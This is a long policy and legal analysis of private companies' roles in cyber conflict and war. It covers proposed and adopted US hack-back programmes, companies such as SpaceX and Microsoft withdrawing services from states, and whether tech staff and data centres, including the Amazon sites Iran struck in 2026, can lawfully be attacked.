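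In August 2025, Rep. David Schweikert introduced a bill to license private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals. His office complained in *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) that foreign governments were backing some of them. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, Uren (2025) liked the idea of private hacking in some circumstances but did not expect the bill to pass as written.

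A Senate bill that Mike Lee proposed in July 2026 would go further by letting licensed Americans act against "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign adversaries", according to Office of Sen. Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). Under the terms described in PolicyRisk's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, the president would set the operators' required qualifications and the size of their security bond. Operators could use malware outside the United States and seize digital assets, with some of the money going back to American victims and some funding future bounties. Hardy wrote in September 2026 that the bill was not advancing.

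Privateering paid because merchant ships carried valuable cargo. Criminals and North Korean state hackers who hold stolen cryptocurrency offer a similar reward. But a group like Strontium steals information and has little that a privateer could sell. Licensed companies would therefore have more reason to pursue thieves than spies, unless the government paid them.

### The American programme of 2026

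In December 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to enlist companies against both criminal and state-sponsored hackers, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). The strategy the White House released in March, *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), was vaguer. It promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", but did not specify the incentives or give companies permission to break into computers. The national cyber director had said that he was not talking about companies "engaged in a cyber offensive campaign" and wanted them to share information so that the government could respond, according to Briefly's *National cyber director doesn't envision industry doing offensive hacking*.

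The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August, lets vetted American companies secretly enter foreign criminals' systems to collect information. It also lets them disrupt or destroy those systems. A company must first propose each operation to the government. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, consult each other, review the plan and give written approval. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company hits an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report it. The government may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

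The programme is much closer to hiring contractors than to licensing privateers. A company that hacked back on its own would still commit a crime. The memorandum relies on an exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the lawfully authorised activities of law enforcement agencies, and treats the company as acting for the government. Hardy points out that no court has tested whether the exception covers private companies. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the programme as a shift in the American approach. Another firm's guide, Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), identifies both new business and new risks for security companies.

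The memorandum excludes any group that is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. This rules out Strontium and Star Blizzard, and Hardy complains that the programme leaves out the state-linked hackers who do the most damage. But the exclusion is narrow, because the government will assume a group is independent unless there is "clear intelligence" to the contrary. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, this definition of an independent group is broad enough to include criminal groups that receive state support.

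Under the rule, the less American agencies know about who a group works for, the easier the group is to target. A company could attack what looked like a criminal gang and discover that it was part of a foreign intelligence service. The foreign state would probably blame the US government, since American officials would have approved the operation in writing.

It is also unclear why established companies would join. The memorandum allows them to make commercial agreements with other businesses that supply information about threats, but it does not set out how anyone will pay for the operations. Microsoft can already seize domains with a court's approval, without exposing its staff to prosecution abroad for hacking. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the effort's success depends on details that are still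 missing.

The administration gave the programme's directors 60 days, until 11 October, to write its operating procedures. Four days after that deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

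## What happens when a company refuses service to a state?

A company can close a government's account much as it closes a hacker's. Refusing service is a separate power from defending a customer, and it takes less skill because the company doesn't have to find an intruder or analyse malicious software. It only needs the customer to depend on something it supplies every day. This power has affected the fighting in Ukraine, and officials told Reuters in October 2026 that the White House had used it too.

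### How a company cuts off a customer

How a company cuts off service depends on the product. A cloud company can disable one subscription, such as a customer's storage, and leave the rest running. Business software regularly checks that a user has a valid licence, so cancelling the licence can lock people out of their old emails and files as well as the program.

Starlink gives its owner, SpaceX, finer control. Its terminals are dishes about the size of a pizza box. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells and can turn off service in any of them, which is called geofencing. An engineer says in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* that SpaceX also knows where each terminal is. It can therefore block terminals one by one, block any that move faster than a set speed, or accept only those on a whitelist of approved terminals.

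Goods already sold are harder to withdraw. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones in huge numbers, with altered software, as Ulrike Franke explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *How companies go to war*. A company also has less power when its service can be replaced. When Cogent and Lumen, which carry internet traffic between countries, stopped serving Russia that year, Russian operators looked for other routes. This caused congestion as far away as Kazakhstan, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022), but Russia stayed online.

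An army that relies on Starlink has no such alternative ready. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, which work only with SpaceX's satellites. The European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals there. Offices also struggle to change suppliers quickly. Ludo Baauw, who runs a Dutch cloud company and would gain from customers leaving Microsoft, estimated that a typical move takes six months to three years, according to NL Times' *Microsoft's ICC email block triggers Dutch concerns over dependence on U.S. tech* (2025).

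### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Elon Musk switched on Starlink in Ukraine on 26 February 2022, hours after a Ukrainian minister asked for it on Twitter. That September, Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats that needed a Starlink connection. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered his engineers to turn off coverage there. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded his account was flawed.

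In both versions, Musk made the decision and the boats had no connection. Chatham House quotes him as saying that SpaceX would otherwise have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also said in 2023 that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's permission, which would have given him a legal reason to refuse in addition to his fear of escalation.

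In July 2025 Reuters reported a different incident, in an investigation that The Asian Age published as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced, Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff then deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said the army failed to surround Russian troops at Beryslav because of the outage. Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

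Ukrainian troops lost their Starlink connection in autumn 2022. Chatham House describes Starlink failing in newly liberated areas in October, but could not tell whether SpaceX was restricting Ukraine or trying to stop Russians from using captured terminals. Reuters reported that Musk ordered a shutdown, but this is disputed. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had promised in March 2025 that Starlink would "never turn off its terminals", according to Zadorozhnyy in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

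Musk probably gave the order, since three witnesses agree that he did, but they were anonymous and could only say what they believed his motive was. They thought he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted, so it is hard to judge how much the outage contributed to the failure at Beryslav.

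### The Pentagon contract

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. She gave no details. Chatham House suggests that SpaceX may have wanted to avoid becoming a target, since Russia had threatened private companies that helped Ukraine attack Russian forces.

In June 2023 the Pentagon announced, without disclosing the terms, that it had a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine, according to SBS's *Ignorance and a big ego* (2023). Private donations and an American aid agency had helped to pay for the service until then. The contract gave Ukraine steadier funding and gave SpaceX a strong reason not to act alone, because the American government is one of its largest customers. By 2025 the company held about $22 billion in federal contracts. But the contract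 could protect Ukraine from Musk only while Washington wanted the service to continue.

Ukraine's defence ministry also asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russia, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

### Blocking Russian terminals

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports from 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. By the end of 2025 they were attaching terminals to attack drones. Jamming has little effect on these drones, and their operators can steer them in real time. According to The Insider, Ukraine began its campaign against them after an attack on a passenger train.

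By 31 January 2026, Starlink terminals in Ukraine no longer worked at speeds above 90 kilometres per hour. This disconnected fast drones but not terminals on the ground. The next day Musk wrote that the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked, TechSpot reported. On 2 February the Ukrainian cabinet created a whitelist of terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). Owners had to register their terminals, which civilians could do at government service centres. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* adds that officials at first updated the list once a day, so an owner might have to wait for a connection.

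Russian troops reported mass disruption on 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russian units had "lost all control" and their assaults had stopped in many places, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. He had reason to stress the damage, but the Russian troops' complaints support his general point. The whitelist also disconnected Ukrainian units that had not registered in time.

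SpaceX had long been able to locate terminals, but near the front line a terminal's location doesn't show who has it. Only Ukraine could supply that information. The whitelist therefore gave the Ukrainian government much of the control over which terminals worked in its country, while SpaceX kept the technical ability to disconnect any of them.

### The restrictions of October 2026

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection on fast-moving drones. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) relayed the first reports, from Beskrestnov and the activist Serhii Sternenko. The restriction affected attack drones and the interceptors that shoot down Russian drones. On 15 October the defence ministry announced that Starshield was working again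 at speeds of up to 160 kilometres per hour. But NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) had given the original limit as 100 miles per hour (about 161 kilometres per hour), so it is unclear how much service SpaceX restored.

Sources disagree about what caused the disruption. Reuters cited two American officials and one Western official who said that the White House had directed the Pentagon to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) notes that the officials did not specify who had issued the order. A senior American official denied that President Trump had asked for it, and the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction". Musk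 gave another explanation later that month, saying that the Ukrainian military had broken the terms of service by using civilian Starlink for drone attacks and that the loophole had closed the week before, according to *Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

Musk's explanation and the officials' account to Reuters both describe a deliberate restriction, not a malfunction. Musk may have been talking about a separate measure, since he referred to the civilian system and Ukraine's complaints concerned the military one. Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian oil refineries. That would have given the White House a motive to order the restriction, but it doesn't prove that anyone there did.

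Zelensky called the slowdown a "big mistake" and a matter of political will. Republican senator Thom Tillis announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role in it. At the end of October, Khimich did not expect a ready solution (*The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026).

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft faced three disputes over withdrawn services in 2025. The Guardian reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Employees had already been protesting against the company's work for Israel, and in May Fortune (2025) quoted one who accused Microsoft's leaders of lying about how Israel used Azure.

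Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations and noted that its terms of service forbid this kind of surveillance. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that the reviewers had not opened the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The reviewers had instead used Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith said that Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

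Microsoft made this decision itself, under pressure from journalists and its own staff. The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported, in extracts collected by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

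### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 per cent. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its fuel stations. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, which lost access to its own data and tools. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's sanctions.

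Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract by suspending services. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued it a notice, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). A Microsoft spokesperson told the Free Press Journal that the company was committed to its customers in India and was in discussions with the EU (*Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*).

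The suspension followed EU sanctions, not American or Indian ones. Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe, so it had reason to be cautious about EU law. Once an Indian court was involved, it also had to consider its position in India. The case ended too quickly for a judge to rule on whether the sanctions had required the suspension. Nayara also had to cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

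### Microsoft and the prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions. Those who do risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

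That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). It later told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Smith repeated the denial in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

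These statements did not settle who had disconnected Khan, because a company can cut off one user while continuing to serve the court. In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When the MP Martin Wrigley said that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

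Both versions could be largely true. The court's administrators may have disabled Khan's account after Microsoft explained that it could not lawfully keep serving him. The pressure came from American sanctions in either case, but nobody has published the discussions that would show how much choice the court had.

### Judgement, law or business?

A company may refuse service on its own judgement, because its home state requires it to, or to protect its business. These motives overlap, so the table also gives a reason to doubt each classification.

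| Refusal | Most likely ground | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Own judgement | Musk also cited American sanctions |
| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | Own judgement | SpaceX disputes the report |
| Limits on Ukrainian drones, 2023 | Own judgement | SpaceX may have feared Russian retaliation |
| Russian terminals, 2026 | Own judgement, at Ukraine's request | SpaceX was not permitted to serve Russia anyway |
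| Starshield, October 2026 | Home state's order | The White House called it a malfunction, and Musk cited the terms of service |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Own judgement | Protests and bad publicity also threatened the business |
| Nayara, 2025 | Protecting the business | Microsoft may have thought EU law required it |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Home state's law | Microsoft says the court decided |

A company's terms of service don't reliably show why it refused service, because they are broad enough to justify a decision made for another reason, and the company can leave them unenforced for years. The home state can also exert its power in more than one way. A supplier that violates sanctions law can be prosecuted, whereas the order that Reuters described in October 2026 went through the Pentagon, which buys the service.

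No American company openly defied an American order in these cases. Musk and Microsoft used their own judgement where Washington had left them room to. But eight public cases are a small sample, and it excludes customers who lose a service without publicity. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon and the withdrawal of its AI models in June 2026 raised similar questions about who decides.

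### How governments have responded

Some officials want stronger contracts. In 2025 Musk threatened to retire a spacecraft that NASA needs to carry astronauts, then withdrew the threat. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of the agency, argued that the government needed "contractual assurances" against losing such services. Milward told MPs that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts. Nayara's quick recovery suggests that lawsuits can work. But a lawsuit is too slow for an army that loses its communications during an attack, and no contract allows an American company to ignore a valid American order.

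Milward also mentioned encryption and Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected for a time. Encryption doesn't keep a service running. Azure Local would give a ministry some time to find another supplier, though it suits only certain kinds of work.

In October 2023 Taiwan's president pledged $1.3 billion to build an alternative to Starlink, a satellite internet network under Taiwanese control. Franke explains that Taiwan had particular reason to doubt Starlink because Musk had endorsed Beijing's position on Taiwan and his car company, Tesla, depends heavily on the Chinese market. A second network is expensive because a government has to pay for it in peacetime, when the existing one still works.

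By May 2025, at least ten vital public organisations in the Netherlands had asked Baauw's company how to reduce their reliance on American clouds. He was helping hospitals and others keep copies of their emails in the country, so that staff could still read them if Microsoft cut off access. The Dutch government talks to the ICC's suppliers to prevent "overcompliance", the withdrawal of more services than the sanctions require.

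The ICC confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German state. Months later it was still using Microsoft products, and outsiders could not tell how far the change had gone. Dutch ministries had a similar difficulty. Their openBSW project was meant to let them work together more independently, but it still used Microsoft's management software.

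## Can companies that help a country at war be lawfully attacked?

A company that keeps serving a country at war risks having the enemy treat its staff, satellites or data centres as targets. Iran did so in March 2026, when its drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Whether such an attack is lawful depends mainly on what the particular person or building was doing for the military at the time, and much less on the company's nationality or public sympathies.

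Attacks on these companies are governed by the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides regardless of who started the war. The most important rules are in Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it, but Iran, Israel and the United States have not. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains that the same basic rules on choosing targets are part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

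### When civilians lose their protection

Article 51 of the Protocol, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines a direct part. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, proposed a test in guidance it published in 2009. An act counts only if it meets all three conditions:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and objects.
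2. Direct causation: the harm follows in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. Belligerent nexus: the specific purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

Interfering with an army's computer network can count as military harm, even without violence. The causation condition excludes most employees of technology companies. Workers in an ammunition factory build up an army's capacity to do harm but don't inflict it themselves, so they remain civilians even though the enemy may lawfully bomb the factory. The ICRC treats suppliers of electricity, fuel and financial services in the same way. Some of the experts it consulted doubted that this protection could hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War.

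Only the individual who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack, and only while doing so. An enemy may not attack a company's whole workforce because one analyst has taken part. But civilians have no legal right to fight, so an enemy that captures the analyst can prosecute them for acts that would be lawful for a soldier.

The guidance is not binding, and the United States has not adopted it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. The manual's approach is to consider all the circumstances together, which can include acts that contribute substantially to an enemy's ability to sustain combat. If Russia applied that broader standard, it could claim a right to target more of the Americans who help Ukraine.

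### The analyst who removes malware

Suppose an analyst at a foreign security company removes Russian malware from the network of a Ukrainian ministry that keeps civil records. In Zero Day's *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict*, Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, said that removing malware helped Ukraine's war effort in a general sense but was not direct participation. Schmitt, who also directed the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, saw no problem with protecting banks. The analyst is almost certainly still a civilian, because keeping marriage or property records available does not harm Russia's armed forces.

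The answer changes if the same analyst defends a military command system. Schmitt considered defending military networks direct assistance to the war effort, which Russia could use to justify an attack. Gill made no exception for military networks in his comments to Zero Day, because he thought removing malware did not amount to an attack.

The ICRC guidance supports Schmitt on this point. It treats defending military objectives against enemy attack as direct participation, and it lists clearing the enemy's mines among the acts that cause enough military harm. Removing malware before it disables a command system has much the same effect as clearing a mine. But Schmitt also included anything that helps Ukraine sustain the war, which would cover much of the general support that the guidance excludes.

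Routine work for an army is harder to classify. Microsoft's signature for detecting the FoxBlade malware was available to every computer running Defender, so it was not specifically meant to harm Russian forces. An analyst who hunts for intruders in an army's network during a battle is more likely to be a lawful target.

Passing on information can be riskier than removing malware. If a company knowingly tells Ukraine where to find a Russian system and Ukraine then attacks it, Gill thinks the company may have taken part in hostilities. Recorded Future, an American company whose licence allows only defensive use, gave Ukraine about $10 million worth of software. It also gave Ukraine access to its threat intelligence, which could be useful for attacks as well.

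Microsoft told Zero Day that it took no part in offensive operations and that there was therefore "no meaningful risk" of blurring the line between government and civilian combatants. This claim was too confident, because the law does not protect people from attack merely because their work is defensive.

### The data centre that holds civil registers

Article 52 of the Protocol has a separate test for objects. An attacker must show that the object contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian. A data centre is normally judged by its present use or its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must presume the object to be civilian.

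A data centre that stores only records of births, marriages and property is therefore protected, even if its owner has contracts with an army elsewhere. Just Security stresses that the particular building must serve the military to be a lawful target.

Some registers are less clearly civilian. An army might use a population register to call up soldiers, and tax records help a government pay for the war. The American manual does not require an object's contribution to military action to be direct, whereas a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, wanted a close connection between the object and the fighting. The study group's approach would usually protect tax records, but an attacker could argue under the American one that they are a lawful target.

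### The data centre that also runs military software

If the same building also runs software that an army uses to plan operations, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective. In The Intercept (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague called this the dominant legal view. Past military use isn't enough, so a centre that once trained an AI model for an army does not remain a target after the work has moved elsewhere.

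The attacker must still apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian servers in the centre, because they regard the centre as a single military object. The ICRC would count damage to any servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. It would also require the attacker to take feasible precautions to spare them, perhaps by hacking the military software to disable it instead of bombing the building.

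Both approaches count people killed or injured, including patients who foreseeably die because a hospital has lost its systems, but not inconvenience. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service counts when nobody suffers physical harm, or whether data is an "object". This uncertainty leaves civil registers in a shared building poorly protected. Destroying the only copy of a property register could leave thousands of people unable to prove what they own, even if nobody is injured.

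According to Just Security, destroying one data centre still brings a definite advantage when the army can continue from a backup site. But the advantage is small, so it would justify less civilian harm. Backup copies of civilian data also reduce the harm an attack does to civilians.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are more doubtful that bombing a shared data centre is lawful. They argue that the attack may be indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. This objection is weaker on the dominant view, because the building the attacker is aiming at is itself a military objective.

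### Russia's warnings about commercial satellites

In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation. He was complaining about the use of Western commercial satellites in Ukraine. The White House replied that the United States would respond to any attack on American infrastructure.

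Russia has part of a legal argument for attacking Starlink satellites. A satellite that connects artillery units or guides drones contributes effectively to military action, whoever owns it. But destroying a single Starlink satellite would bring little military advantage, because thousands of others can carry the traffic. Russia would also have to weigh the danger that debris would pose to other satellites.

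Russian hackers had already attacked one commercial satellite service, Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used its network, which could make it a military objective, but civilians in other countries used it too. Viasat had to replace tens of thousands of modems. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, as Gill describes it, the need to replace equipment is a sign that a cyber operation amounts to an attack.

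### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third centre, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but Iran may not have targeted it. Amazon said a drone had landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026), while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributed the damage to debris from another strike.

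The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to keep running if another zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Customers who had prepared to lose only one zone could therefore lose service. Banks, payment platforms and consumer apps had outages.

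The evidence for later strikes is weaker. Millennium Post relayed a Financial Times report that a drone had hit an Amazon centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and a claim by Iranian state media of an attack on an Oracle centre in Dubai the next day. On 21 July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Three days later the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's remaining building there (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне*).

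The lasting damage is better documented. In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Only one zone there was impaired at first, so later strikes probably caused some of the damage. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

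#### Iran's reasons

Iranian state television linked the March attacks to the centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also argued that the American military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. On 11 March an Iranian news agency listed dozens of other facilities in the region as suitable targets. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* describes a 31 March statement threatening companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

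The Guards gave a different reason in July. They called their attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026).

#### Were the strikes lawful?

Nobody has published evidence that any army was using the Amazon centres. Just Security notes that the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. But armies have a reason to run AI systems close to the fighting, where data arrives faster, so military use of the centres was possible.

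Moffet and Travers consider the March strikes likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues more generally that centres supporting military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances. Klonowska and Schmitt think the public facts are not enough for a definitive judgment. They add that if Iran attacked to find out what the centres were doing, as one translation of the state television report suggests, it broke the rule that an attacker must establish this before attacking.

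On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful. Iran may have had intelligence that it did not release, but it has shown nothing that would overcome the presumption that the data centres were civilian. The reason it gave in July, an American strike on a nuclear site, is even weaker because it does not show that a data centre helps American forces. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran has not joined it, and states disagree about whether customary law contains the same ban.

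The same tests apply to attacks by Iran's opponents. American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them said to be linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX. A missile also struck a data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March. Who owned these data centres does not settle whether they were lawful targets.

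### Can a company's help end its home state's neutrality?

Even if a data centre is a military objective, an attacker needs a separate legal basis for using force in the country that hosts it. This matters for Ukrainian data held abroad. If Ukraine's army ran its software on a server in Germany, the server could qualify as a military objective, but a Russian missile strike on it would still be an attack on Germany. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centres in neutral countries could widen a war.

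Neutrality is the legal position of a state that stays out of a war between others. The duties of neutrality apply to states, not companies. Hague Convention V of 1907 does not require a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting weapons to either side, or to stop them from using privately owned telephone and telegraph cables. If the state restricts such trade or access, it must do so equally for both sides and ensure that cable owners also treat both sides equally.

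Schmitt told Zero Day that Microsoft could not violate neutrality by helping Ukraine, but that the United States could by letting Microsoft use US territory to do it. The 1907 convention weakens his argument because it permits private exports, but it is uncertain whether protecting another country's networks resembles selling goods or providing a cable. The United States also restricted trade with Russia while encouraging its companies to help Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with treating both sides equally.

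Supporters of "qualified neutrality" argue that a state may help the victim of aggression without joining the war. Normally the UN Security Council would identify the aggressor, but Russia can veto its decisions. The General Assembly condemned Russia's aggression six days after the invasion of Ukraine. Its resolution was not binding, but Western governments could cite it to justify sending weapons.

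A state becomes a party to a war when its own forces, or people whose acts legally count as the state's, take part in the fighting. Breaching neutrality does not automatically make it one. A state that jointly planned combat operations would come much closer to being a party than one that allowed a company to protect a ministry. If a state let a company join military operations from its territory, Russia could claim a right to stop the company. Gill thinks Russia could use force only if no other remedy were available, and Schmitt doubts that it could plead self-defence while committing aggression itself.

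### When does a state answer for a company?

A company's nationality does not make its acts those of its home state. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is responsible for a company's acts if the company is exercising governmental powers given to it by the state's law, if it is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own. Paying a company is not enough to make the state responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that American funding, training and weapons did not make the United States responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, because it did not have effective control of the operations in question.

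Microsoft acted on its own initiative against FoxBlade, and an American official's help in warning other countries did not amount to control. If a company broke into foreign computers under the American programme of August 2026, the United States would probably be responsible, because its officials must approve each operation in writing. A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act if it knowingly lets a company use its territory to violate another state's rights.

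Satellite companies are a special case because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to supervise those activities. The United States therefore cannot treat Starlink as a purely private matter, though lawyers disagree about whether the treaty makes every act of a satellite company an act of the state.

### Separating military from civilian computing

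The remedy lawyers most often propose is to run military software and civilian services in separate buildings. Moffet and Travers consider this a duty of states and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. The Protocol and customary law require states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, but lawyers have not agreed whether these include complete separation.

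Some separate sites already exist. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, served by data centres in Iowa and Virginia, for the Pentagon. Amazon makes portable data centres that the military can use on its own. South Korea built a dedicated defence data centre. When North Korean hackers attacked it, they reached the military's data, but the separation protected civilian services.

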